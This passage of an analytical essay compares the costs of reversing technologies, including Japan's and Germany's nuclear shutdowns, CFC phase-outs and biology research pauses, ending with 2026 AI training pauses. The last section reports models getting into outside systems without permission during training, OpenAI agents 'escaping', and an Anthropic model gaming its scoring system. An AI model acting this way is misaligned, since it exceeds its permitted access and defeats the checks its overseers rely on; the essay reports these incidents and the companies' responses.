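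In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) asked whether the higher electricity prices also caused deaths. Each region of Japan had a single electricity company, which needed the ministry's permission to change its prices. Prices therefore followed the companies' costs rather than household demand, and they rose most where companies had relied on reactors. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose 38 per cent in the Tokyo region and 33 per cent in Hokkaido, but only 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had used very little nuclear power.

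The researchers used monthly data from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014. They compared prices with households' spending on electricity and found that a 10 per cent price rise cut consumption by about 3 per cent two months later, once people had seen their bills. They also estimated that a full day below freezing raised the death rate by about 0.67 per cent compared with a mild day. A 10 per cent rise in electricity prices increased the effect of freezing hours on deaths by about a third, but prices made no clear difference at other temperatures. The additional deaths came from cardiovascular disease, which cold is known to aggravate.

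By this method, higher prices caused about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 over four years. Those cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national total would be over 4,500. Neidell and colleagues compare this with a projected 130 deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation around Fukushima.

That comparison doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake, because the accident had already happened and running the other reactors would not have saved any of its victims. A fair comparison would weigh the deaths from cold against any accidents that the shutdown prevented.

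The estimate of 1,280 could also be too high or too low. It could be too high because it attributes the whole price increase to the shutdown. Okinawa had no reactors, yet its prices rose by 14 per cent, so part of the increase elsewhere must have had other causes, such as expensive oil. It could be too low because it appears to apply an average yearly increase of 5.8 per cent to each year separately, although households in 2014 were still paying for the increases of the previous three years. It also leaves out deaths from the smoke of the additional fossil fuels, and such deaths make up most of the estimated cost of Germany's exit.

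The national figure is weaker than the one for the cities. Freezing weather is rare in most of urban Japan. Hokkaido has about 2,000 freezing hours a year, but the Tokyo region has only 43 and Kansai 31. More people in Hokkaido also heat their homes with kerosene or gas. The result held when the researchers left out the northern regions, but it then depended on very few freezing hours. He and Tanaka (2020) found that Japan's energy-saving campaigns after the accident raised deaths in hot weather. Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect of prices in hot weather, and suggest that the campaigns reduced summer electricity use more than prices did. Expensive electricity plausibly kills people in winter, but 4,500 is only a rough indication of how many.

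### Fifteen restarts in a decade

Japan will never reopen 21 of its 54 reactors, including the six at Fukushima Daiichi. Utilities had restarted 15 of the other 33 by January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s TEPCO restarts world’s biggest nuclear plant*, and the total was still 15 in September. They have restarted about three reactors every two years since 2015. The government wants nuclear power to supply 20 per cent of Japan's electricity by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10 per cent. This would require most of the 33 reactors, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026).

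Reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, was the fifteenth to restart, after sitting idle for 13 years and 10 months. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also ran Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO has spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen ($7.4 billion) on safety at the plant since 2011, including backup power and a reservoir for emergency cooling, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant*. Alarms interrupted the restart twice, and commercial operation began on 16 April 2026, seven weeks later than planned. Half of the staff at reactor 6 had never worked at an operating plant.

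The spending may still pay off. The ministry's 3.1 trillion yen works out to about 57 billion yen a year for each of the 54 reactors. Reactor 6 is about one and a half times the average size, so on this basis it would save some 86 billion yen a year. Only reactors 6 and 7 have approval to restart. If the 1.2 trillion yen is split equally between them, each would need about seven years of savings to cover its half. Reactor 7 will not be ready until August 2029 at the earliest.

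The same calculation suggests that leaving reactor 6 idle for almost 14 years cost about 1.2 trillion yen in lost savings, as much as all the safety work at the plant. The true loss was probably smaller, because oil was unusually expensive when the ministry made its estimate. Part of the delay was unavoidable, since TEPCO needed time to build the new defences.

TEPCO's electricity prices are at least 10 per cent higher than those of the two companies in western Japan that have restarted more reactors. TEPCO had already set its prices on the assumption that reactors 6 and 7 would run, so the restart did not lower them immediately. Hokkaido Electric plans to cut household bills by 11 per cent if its Tomari plant reopens, which it expects in 2027. Hokkaido is also where cheaper electricity would save the most lives, if Neidell and colleagues are right.

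Restarting a reactor in Japan requires the regulator's approval and, in practice, the consent of the governor. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025) reports that before Niigata's governor agreed to the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart, TEPCO offered 100 billion yen for new businesses and jobs, and the national government promised to pay for all the evacuation routes. Courts and the regulator can also keep a reactor from running. In March 2016 a court stopped a reactor at Takahama only weeks after its restart. In November 2024 the regulator rejected an application for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

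Trust has been the hardest thing to rebuild. In January 2026, the month reactor 6 started, Chubu Electric disclosed that it might have underestimated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. The regulator later announced that the company had tried to cover up evidence. On 14 September Chubu withdrew its application to restart two reactors there, and its president and chairman resigned (*Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026)). The scandal revived public distrust of nuclear power, so other companies may also face closer scrutiny.

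In May 2023, Japan passed a law that lets owners exclude some of the time a reactor spends offline from the limit on its working life. The reactor can therefore make up some of its lost production later, as it could under Germany's 2002 exit law.

### What would it cost to restart Germany's reactors?

Germany made no such allowance in 2011. Its nuclear law now ends the right to operate each reactor and requires the owner to dismantle it promptly. The last three reactors received their dismantling licences between April 2023 and September 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026).

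The idea of reopening Germany's closed nuclear reactors returned in 2026, when the war in Iran drove up energy prices. In April, three years after the last closures, the conservatives' parliamentary leader Jens Spahn proposed examining a restart. In June, a group of former plant managers wrote to the government that the recently closed reactors could run again. They based their case on a report by two pro-nuclear organisations, the US consultancy Radiant Energy Group and the German group Nuklearia.

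| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nukem, a German company that dismantles nuclear plants, March 2025 | €1–3 billion per plant | Six reactors, possible by 2030 |
| Radiant, earlier study | €320 million to €1.5 billion per reactor | Up to nine reactors |
| Spahn, April 2026 | €9–10 billion | Recently closed reactors; based on earlier studies |
| Radiant, as cited by the economy ministry | €11.9 billion | Apparently the six reactors that closed last |
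| Radiant, as cited in parliament, July 2026 | About €19 billion | 12 gigawatts, or about nine large reactors |

The first two rows come from Shanahan's *Hormuz Reopens the Nuclear File*, and Spahn's figure comes from Világgazdaság's *Óriási csalódás* (2026). The last row comes from *Aktueller Stand des Rückbaus deutscher Kernkraftwerke* (Schmidt, Holm and colleagues, 2026), a list of questions to the government from the opposition party AfD. Its figure works out at about €2.1 billion per reactor, well above the top of Radiant's earlier range. Dismantling may have raised the cost, but the newer figure may also include more modernisation.

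Radiant's 2026 report assumes that dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that up to 14 reactors could return, some with a higher output than before. ParlamentníListy.cz's *Německá chyba, kterou nelze opravit?* cites the tabloid Bild's estimate that restarting the first five would take about four years.

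The figure of 14 is hard to believe. Germany had 17 reactors in 2010, five of them in Bavaria. In January 2025 the Bayerische Staatsregierung (2025), Bavaria's state government, could imagine reopening only one of those five, Isar 2. That leaves at most 13 nationwide, even if all 12 reactors outside Bavaria were in good condition.

Even if the restart cost twice what Radiant expects, the electricity would still cost less than the wholesale price in the summer of 2026. Radiant expects a levelised cost of €33 to €46 per megawatt-hour, which is the constant price that would cover all costs over a plant's remaining life. About €17 of that would repay the €19 billion restart cost, if the reactors run at 90 per cent of capacity for 30 years and investors require the 7.38 per cent return that Radiant assumes. Doubling the restart cost would therefore raise the price to between €50 and €63, compared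 with a wholesale price of about €90. But prices during an energy crisis are a poor guide to the next 30 years, and the calculation depends on Radiant's other costs being right.

The companies that would have to carry out a restart oppose it. PreussenElektra, which owns Isar 2 and Brokdorf, considers its plants impossible to reactivate because it has already removed large components. RWE points to its legal duty to dismantle (Ratzsch (2026), in *ROUNDUP*), and EnBW calls its own dismantling essentially irreversible. These companies know the condition of their plants best, but they have little to gain from reopening a dispute that the government paid €2.4 billion to settle. The former managers admit that operators have no interest in a restart under current rules, and they hope for other investors.

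Much of the disagreement about whether a restart is possible is about cost. Radiant counts even extensively dismantled plants as candidates for restart, since builders can replace missing parts. PreussenElektra presumably means that so much would have to be replaced that the project would no longer be a restart. When asked for the point of no return, the Bayerische Staatsregierung took a position between the two, replying that the cost rises the longer dismantling continues.

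The federal government has not produced its own estimate. The economy ministry told a parliamentary committee that no reliable estimate was possible, and that Radiant had not accounted clearly for licensing, financing or waste (taz's *Nach Forderungen aus Union*). According to a Bundestag committee report, the Greens called Radiant's work pseudo-scientific, saying it relies on newspaper articles and anonymous statements. Both objections are reasons to distrust the low figures. But Realtid's *Tyskland kan slå igång kärnkraften igen* relays a report that ministries avoid even analysing a restart, so the lack of a reliable estimate is partly the government's own choice.

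Politics is the larger obstacle. Chancellor Friedrich Merz regrets the nuclear exit but calls it irreversible. His economy minister, Katherina Reiche, is interested in small modular reactors, a newer type, but rejects a return to the old ones (Peters and Klute 2026, *Der Atomausstieg als strategischer Fehler*). The Social Democrats, who govern with Merz's party, oppose nuclear power altogether. Most Germans now consider the exit a mistake, but parliament has no majority for changing the law. Even if the law changed, investors would have to trust a country that adopted three different nuclear policies in eleven years.

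### Belgium and Palisades

Changing the law achieves little when a plant's owner does not want to continue, as happened in Belgium. A 2003 law required the country's seven nuclear reactors to close after 40 years. Three had closed by the time parliament repealed the law in May 2025, and the owner, the French company Engie, still shut two more later that year. The last two will run until 2035, but only because the government had negotiated an extension with Engie before the repeal. In return, Engie demanded major concessions, including the right to end its liability for the cost of its nuclear waste by paying a fixed €15 billion.

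The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan closed in May 2022, and a company called Holtec bought it to dismantle it. Holtec then decided to restart it while the main equipment was still in place. The US Department of Energy backed the project with a loan of up to $1.52 billion, and the state of Michigan added $300 million. Inspections in 2024 found corrosion in many of the steam generator tubes, which needed repair. The US regulator restored the plant's operating status in August 2025, more than three years after the closure.

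| Plant | Condition | Reported amount | Per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7 | Maintained throughout | $7.4 billion spent on safety | About $2,700 |
| Palisades | Closed, but largely intact | Loan of up to $1.52 billion | About $1,900 |
| German reactors | Partly dismantled | Radiant's €19 billion | About €1,600 |

The estimate for the partly dismantled plants is no higher than the other two, even though they would be expected to cost the most. Some of the difference is due to local conditions, since TEPCO had to protect its plant against earthquakes and tsunamis, and some of its spending benefits the whole site. But the first two rows show money that has been committed, while the third is a forecast by people who want the project to go ahead. The comparison suggests that €19 billion is too low.

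### How much is it worth paying to keep a plant usable?

An owner who might want a plant back can maintain it, as Japan's utilities did, or dismantle it and accept a higher bill later. Maintenance makes sense if it costs less than the expected saving. Let *D* be the extra cost of restarting after dismantling, *p* the chance that anyone will want to restart, *T* the number of years until then and *r* the discount rate. The most that is worth paying each year is

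*p* × *D* × *r* ÷ ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1)

Nukem's range gives a rough value for *D*. If a well-preserved German reactor would cost €1 billion to restart and a largely dismantled one €3 billion, *D* is €2 billion. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the owner can justify spending up to about €175 million a year on preservation if a restart in ten years is certain, or about €17 million a year if the chance is one in ten.

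Postponing dismantling saves money even if the plant never restarts. As in the earlier German example, delaying a €1 billion dismantling bill by ten years saves about €260 million, enough to cover about €30 million of upkeep a year. Adding the expected saving from a one-in-ten chance of a restart would justify spending about €45 million a year. These estimates ignore the loss of workers who know the plant, which would make later dismantling more expensive.

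Staff are likely to be a large part of the upkeep. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa employs about 6,700 people, or roughly 960 for each of its seven reactors. If an idle German reactor needed a third as many, at an assumed €80,000 each, wages alone would cost about €26 million a year. At odds of one in ten, the saving on a restart would not justify that expense by itself, but the two savings combined would. Preservation is therefore easiest to defend for a few years, while a change of policy is still realistic. Zwentendorf's owners made much the same judgement when they gave up full preservation at the end of 1984, six years after the referendum.

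Upkeep also reduces the cost of a restart by less than the formula implies. TEPCO kept its reactors intact but still had to meet new safety rules and train people who had never seen a reactor run. If the owner has to pay some restart costs however well it maintains the plant, *D* is less than €2 billion and the owner can afford to spend less on upkeep.

A cheaper way to keep a restart possible is to remove the easily replaced parts of a plant first and the reactor vessel and steam generators last. This costs little if the plant is never restarted. PreussenElektra can no longer fully follow this order at its plants because some of the large components are already gone.

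## What separates cheap reversals from costly ones?

Leaving a technology tends to cost less when people can get the same service another way, have time to switch, and own little equipment that only the old technology can use. But every condition that seems to explain one of the five cases fits another poorly.

| | Germany's reactors | Zwentendorf | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Gain of function, 2014–2017 |
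|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | All 17 reactors | One finished reactor, before it first ran | Production, with a few exemptions | Some experiments for seven months; others until laboratories met strict rules | New federal money for up to 21 projects |
| Stage of investment | In use for at least 22 years by 2011 | Construction complete, no income yet | Mature industry, with equipment in homes, cars and factories | Early research with little equipment | Laboratories and grants in place |
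| Substitute | Coal, imports and gas at once; more renewables later | Other power stations | Several, some ready and some not | Safer genes, weakened bacteria, containment | Other research; safer methods for some questions |
| Notice given | None for eight reactors; 4 to 12 years for nine | A few months between the call for a referendum and the vote | About eight years, but under four for the final US deadline | None for the moratorium | None |
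| Who paid | People who breathe the smoke; electricity customers, owners and taxpayers | Mostly public utilities, and through them taxpayers and customers | Buyers of equipment, car owners, patients, taxpayers | Universities, taxpayers, some researchers | Researchers without an exception, and their institutions |
| Best cost estimate | €3–8 billion a year up to 2019 | None for replacing the electricity; about €2.1 billion of construction was already sunk | About $2 billion a year for the United States | Two or three years of delay at most | No total; 11 projects waited 38 months or more, or ended |
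| Quality of the estimate | Peer reviewed, but sensitive to the number of deaths and the value of a life | Fair for construction; the cost of the reversal is unknown | A forecast that later price data roughly support | One committee member's judgement | Reliable on time, but nobody has valued the lost work |

The amounts in the table can't be used to rank the cases. The German figure is an annual cost to society, mostly from deaths. The Austrian figure is money the owners had spent before the decision, and the CFC figure is a forecast of what companies and their customers would pay to comply. The two pauses in biology have no monetary figure.

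A reversal can be cheap in total or cheap for each person or machine affected, and different conditions lower each of these costs. The gain-of-function pause cost little in total because it affected few people, but a scientist who did not get an exception lost more than three years. Replacing CFCs cost billions, but the forecast cost was only $60 per new refrigerator.

Eight conditions are worth testing against the cases:

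- a usable substitute
- little capital committed
- assets and skills that people can reuse
- few producers, some of whom gain from the switch
- a schedule known in advance
- a narrow target with exemptions
- a procedure for revising the rule
- agreed rules on who bears the losses

### Substitutes, capital and reuse

The replacement of CFCs in spray cans is the best evidence that a usable substitute keeps the cost of a reversal down. Hydrocarbons were much cheaper than CFCs, and American companies had mostly switched before the 1978 ban.

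Germany's substitute was just as easy to introduce. Jarvis and colleagues report that the country had 172 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2010. The eight reactors that closed in 2011 made up only about 5 per cent of that, and existing coal and gas plants could run for more hours to cover most of the gap. Wholesale prices fell from $70.70 to $41.80 per megawatt-hour between 2010 and 2017 because cheaper coal and a doubling of renewable capacity had a much larger effect than the closures. Yet smoke from the extra coal and gas generation accounts for most of the estimated cost. A substitute that works well for customers can still make a reversal expensive if it harms other people.

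A reversal should also cost less if it comes before anyone has spent much money. Austria's utilities had spent little more than the cost of planning their second nuclear plant, at St. Pantaleon, when they dropped it, and biologists in 1974 had hardly any specialised equipment to leave idle. Zwentendorf was stopped before it was used, but its owners had already paid for it. Germany's reactors had been earning money for decades, and keeping each one open for longer would have required about €500 million of refurbishment, so closing one destroyed less value than closing a new plant would have.

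Rules can also create a need for capital. Recombinant DNA research needed little equipment until NIH's guidelines called for special laboratories. Harvard opened its own only two months before NIH relaxed the rules for *E. coli*.

Even within one case, some parts of an investment are easier to reuse than others. Zwentendorf's *After the referendum*, a short history on the plant's website, reports that its trained employees found jobs elsewhere in the energy industry or in Germany's nuclear sector. The plant's components brought in only about 0.5 per cent of its construction cost. Refrigerant was easier to reuse than reactor parts. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation* (2015) quotes a study that called the recycling of CFCs from car air conditioners a "win-win-win situation" for industry, consumers and the environment.

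Reuse also depends on whether the technology is still used elsewhere. Some of Zwentendorf's staff could move to Germany, and some of its parts had potential buyers there, because Germany was still running reactors. If Germany had also left nuclear power in 1978, Zwentendorf's owners would have recovered even less.

### Producers who gain from the switch

DuPont's hope of profiting from the substitutes made the Montreal Protocol easier to negotiate. It is less clear that this hope lowered the cost of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, since most users switched to something other than the fluorinated substitutes DuPont sold.

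Only four companies owned Germany's reactors, and they also owned coal and gas plants that earned more after the closures. They still went to court because higher profits from coal did not cancel their claims for lost nuclear output. The additional coal burning that produced those profits also harmed public health. Producers who stand to gain can make a reversal politically possible, but they will favour the substitute they can sell, whether or not it is best for everyone else.

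### Notice

Notice helps because equipment wears out anyway. Suppose a government bans the use of a machine that lasts *L* years, announces the ban *N* years ahead, and owners immediately stop buying that type of machine. If the machines in use are spread evenly across all ages, the ban destroys this share of their remaining service life:

(1 − *N*/*L*)²

If machines last 20 years, a ban without notice destroys all their remaining value. Five years' notice reduces the loss to 56 per cent of that, ten years' to 25 per cent and fifteen years' to about 6 per cent. The early years of notice help most, because they let the oldest machines wear out and reduce the loss on all the others. The CFC controls caused even smaller losses than this formula implies, because they banned production but let people keep using their refrigerators.

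Changing the rules halfway through a project raises its cost. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, examines nuclear power as one of several technologies that societies held back. It reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Changes to the safety code during construction added especially to the delay and expense.

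Germany faced years of litigation even though nine reactors had 4 to 12 years' notice of closure. The closure dates left Vattenfall and RWE with production rights they could not use. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), parliament could have avoided this by staggering the closures differently, without postponing the final exit. The virologists affected by the 2014 pause got no notice, but they had little equipment to use up before stopping, so a reliable end date would have helped them more than an early warning. The government had planned a 12-month pause, but it lasted 38 months.

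### Narrow targets and exemptions

The 2014 pause cost little partly because it was narrow and allowed exemptions. The 2025 suspension was broad and allowed none, so it also stopped research that was unlikely to start a pandemic. But an exemption may only postpone a cost, as it did for American patients who used CFC inhalers.

A narrow rule can also stop more than intended if people misunderstand it. Legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives an example in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England, because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The uncertainty about which experiments the 2025 order covered could have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

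### Revising the rules

Recombinant DNA is the clearest case for having a procedure that lets officials change a rule when the evidence changes. NIH lacked a clear procedure for this, so it kept its strict containment rules for at least a year after the Falmouth conference.

But people can rely less on a rule that is easy to change. American universities prepared for a 2024 policy on pathogens that never took effect, and German companies invested in reactors whose extension parliament soon cancelled. The Montreal Protocol's flexibility also had a drawback, since the earlier deadline that governments adopted in 1992 gave owners and manufacturers less time to adapt. A good procedure would set a time for review and specify what evidence could change the rule. Neither NIH's first guidelines nor Germany's changes of policy met that standard.

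### Who bears the losses?

Agreed rules on losses can help, as the Multilateral Fund shows. It paid factories in developing countries the extra cost of switching from CFCs, using a formula that everyone knew in advance. Germany's 2002 nuclear exit also rested on terms that the plant owners had accepted. The 2011 law had no such agreement behind it, and the owners and the government took ten years to agree on compensation.

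The Federal Constitutional Court had to decide which losses deserved compensation, and it treated three kinds differently:

- The 2010 extension had given the reactors an average of 12 more years, and parliament could cancel it without compensation. The companies had received those years through a political decision, not in exchange for anything they had given up, and a few months was too short a time to have adapted to them.
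- The production rights from 2002 had stronger protection, because they were themselves compensation for the original exit. Parliament could not leave two companies unable to use a large part of those rights while their competitors used theirs.
- Parliament had to provide some settlement for investments that companies made between 8 December 2010, when it approved the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced the moratorium. Parliament itself had encouraged that spending.

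None of this was expropriation in the court's view, because the state had not acquired anything.

These distinctions kept the public bill small. World Nuclear News reports that the 2021 settlement paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour the companies could no longer produce. At that rate, the €2.3 billion for unused production rights covers about 69 terawatt-hours. CGEMP's early estimate of the total lost output was 1,804 terawatt-hours, so the companies were compensated for about 4 per cent of it.

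Agreed rules mainly reduce disputes and delay. They do not change the size of the remaining cost, only who pays it. Electricity customers paid for the Shoreham reactor, which never supplied them, under a settlement between the state and the owner. In Germany, the court's ruling concerned only the owners. People who became ill from coal smoke bore most of the estimated cost and received nothing from the settlement.

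### How the conditions affect one another

A substitute is often ready because it is an older technology, and it still has that technology's faults. Germany could immediately replace eight reactors only with existing power stations, many of which burned coal, because wind and solar plants took years to build. The amount of notice therefore affects which substitute people choose, as well as how much equipment they have to scrap. Similarly, in the CFC phase-out, users who quickly switched to HCFCs later had to replace those too.

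The need for new investment also affects whether a firm rule or a flexible one works better. Makers of CFC substitutes would invest only under a limit they expected to last. Biologists could return to work without a new industry, so they had more to gain from rules that NIH could relax quickly.

A narrowly targeted reversal costs less in total partly because it stops less. Harrington and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary regulation. Officials often overestimated the total cost of a rule because it cut pollution by less than they had expected, so they may have overestimated its benefits too. Suppose a rule should cut 50 tonnes of a pollutant for $100 million but cuts only 30 tonnes for $60 million. Its total cost is 40 per cent below the forecast, but each tonne still costs $2 million to cut. If the 2014 pause left most dangerous experiments untouched, its total cost was low because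 it stopped little of the work it was meant to stop.

### Limits of the comparison

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of eight conditions. If each condition either holds or doesn't, there are 256 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. The CFC phase-out had substitutes, producers with something to gain, a schedule, exemptions, a way to revise the treaty and a fund for some of the losses. It went fairly well, but nobody can tell from this one case which of those features mattered most.

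The cases are also not a random sample. They are well documented, which favours large public disputes over projects that a company quietly dropped. All five reversals also took effect, whereas a fair sample would include failed attempts to stop a technology, which can impose costs without reducing the danger. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* mentions one example, the Soviet Union's secret research on biological weapons. When one party secretly breaks a ban, those who comply still give up the technology and remain exposed to it. The illegal production of CFC-11 in China was a smaller failure of this kind.

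The benefits of reversals are even harder to compare than their costs, because nobody can observe an accident that did not happen. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* points out that the benefit of closing reactors depends on the assumed odds of an accident and on how the authorities would treat people living nearby. That treatment can greatly affect the number of deaths. Most of the deaths in the rate AI Impacts uses for nuclear power come from the evacuation around Fukushima, though AI Impacts doubts whether all of them should be included. Cost estimates can also be incomplete. The German estimate of deaths from air pollution counts only residents of Germany, although smoke crosses borders.

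Researchers who study ordinary regulations have firmer evidence, because they can often compare a forecast with the actual outcome. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 such comparisons across nine case studies. He found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, though he warns that the choice of cases may have influenced this finding. Of the five reversals, only the CFC phase-out allows such a comparison. For Zwentendorf and the two pauses in biology, nobody seems to have published a forecast that researchers could now check.

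### What wider surveys add

Maas and AI Impacts have both looked at many more technologies, to learn whether societies could hold back AI. Maas's examples include a 250-year restriction on firearms in Japan, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet plan for an internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. These cases show that governments have given up technologies that looked strategically valuable, but Maas doesn't estimate what any of these decisions cost.

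His explanations still fit part of the pattern. He finds that restraint was more likely when a technology had a long and uncertain path to completion with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. A technology without profitable uses has few customers to compensate and few suppliers to lose business, which makes it both easier and cheaper to abandon. Expensive reversals meet more resistance and happen less often, so a list of abandoned technologies probably contains too many cheap cases.

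Maas also suspects that many cases of restraint left no clear record. Some of those would have cost very little. Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage, so abandoning it left no factory idle and cost customers nothing.

AI Impacts chose its cases in a way that favours large losses. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes a search for technologies that someone had a strong incentive to pursue but did not, because of possible harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then picked three promising ones to investigate, which were nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes CFCs only in a list of plausible cases that the organisation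 has not studied.

| Case | Estimated value forgone | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | $16 billion a year in direct costs, and 2,000 to 20,000 lives | A fifth of the country's electricity comes from new nuclear plants instead of gas or coal |
| Nuclear power, Germany | $3.4 billion a year, and 1,100 lives | The first version of the study by Jarvis and colleagues, before valuing the deaths |
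| Nuclear power, Italy | €1.8 billion a year | A claim by a government that wanted to build reactors |
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Projected climate damage avoided |
| Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars, and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives | Vaccines arrive two to six months earlier |

Only the German row overlaps with the five main cases, and it relies on the same research, so it cannot independently confirm the result. The American row supports the point about substitutes. The $16 billion estimate is based on nuclear power replacing coal and costing $20 less per megawatt-hour, which would require much cheaper construction than the United States has managed recently. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be marginal and lives saved would fall from about 20,000 a year to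 2,000.

Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Nobody has used it, so the trillions are projected benefits, not a measured loss. According to the case study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), opposition worked mainly by preventing research. Before 2006 a taboo kept publications to one or two papers a year, and neither of the two outdoor experiments attempted since 2010 went ahead. The main loss so far is knowledge that research could have produced, including knowledge about safety. Kourilsky made the same complaint about the recombinant DNA rules.

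The projected benefit also depends heavily on whose gains are counted. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year, a hundredth or less of the estimate for the world. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also notes that holding back a technology slows the learning that would make it cheaper. After decades of restraint, a comparison at current prices may therefore understate both the technology's value and the cost of abandoning it.

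Human challenge trials are the hardest case to fit into the pattern. In these trials, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease to learn sooner whether the vaccine works. Delaying them during the COVID-19 pandemic left almost no equipment unused and affected one method of testing, for which ordinary trials could substitute. By most of the eight conditions, the cost should have been small.

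AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) instead estimates that a two-month delay cost the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 lives. The calculation spreads the pandemic's estimated total cost, $10 trillion to $22 trillion, evenly over 25 months and multiplies the monthly figure by two. A second method, which compares deaths in the years before and after vaccines became available, gives only 20,000 lives for the same two months.

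Both methods depend on researchers having been able to finish preparing the trials by July 2020. But according to the same case study, preparation takes at least eight months, and scientists had identified the virus less than eight months earlier. The estimate of six months saved is even weaker. Saving that much time would have required exposing volunteers directly to people who were already ill, and AI Impacts itself calls the estimate very speculative.

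Even if the true loss was a small fraction of these figures, the case suggests that the eight conditions leave out how much time matters when the delay occurs. A year's delay in producing human insulin would have done limited harm, because diabetics already had animal insulin. During a pandemic, a delay of weeks can cause many deaths even if nobody has to scrap any machines.

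## What have pauses and withdrawals in AI cost so far?

Nobody seems to have published an audited cost for any pause or withdrawal in AI. The interruptions have lasted from a few days to several weeks. Most were voluntary, and the companies themselves reported on them. The main cost is probably delay, as in the two biology cases, and much of it will affect models that nobody outside the companies has used yet. Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT is the only case here with independent measurements, and the results differ considerably between two versions of the same research.

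### OpenAI's training pauses

Developers build a large AI model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a huge collection of text and other data. During reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts many tasks, and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. These tasks often involve running code or using other software, so a model can affect other computers before its release.

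In 2026, models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, got into outside computer systems or onto the internet without permission during training or testing.

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, a pause it announced on 18 August. Smaller-scale training and evaluation continued, Fortune (2026) reported, and customers could still use ChatGPT. The largest planned RL run restarted only on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of preparing its Astra model for release. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

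The new safeguards proved insufficient, and OpenAI paused training again in September (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). This wider pause covered both training and internal use of the company's most capable models, so it probably stopped the large run again about three weeks after the restart. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

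### Anthropic's pauses

After the incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks, software and scoring rules that a model trains on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most RL had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments still needed manual review by staff, and others needed a better version of the monitoring system Anthropic had built during the pause.

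Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes this alongside the pauses, but the move was part of an earlier security programme, so its cost is not a cost of responding to the incidents. Anthropic dates the move to early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, before Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July.

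A longer delay followed in November. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely. Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay, and he may extend it if security has not improved enough by January.

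| Company | What stopped | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month from April | Ended |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Most resumed by 31 August; no date known for the rest |
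| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

These are short interruptions compared with the 38-month gain-of-function pause.

### What does a paused training run cost?

A training run is much easier to restart than a reactor. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and can continue from any of them. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its scoring system and went back to a checkpoint from before the problem, losing three days of training but no equipment.

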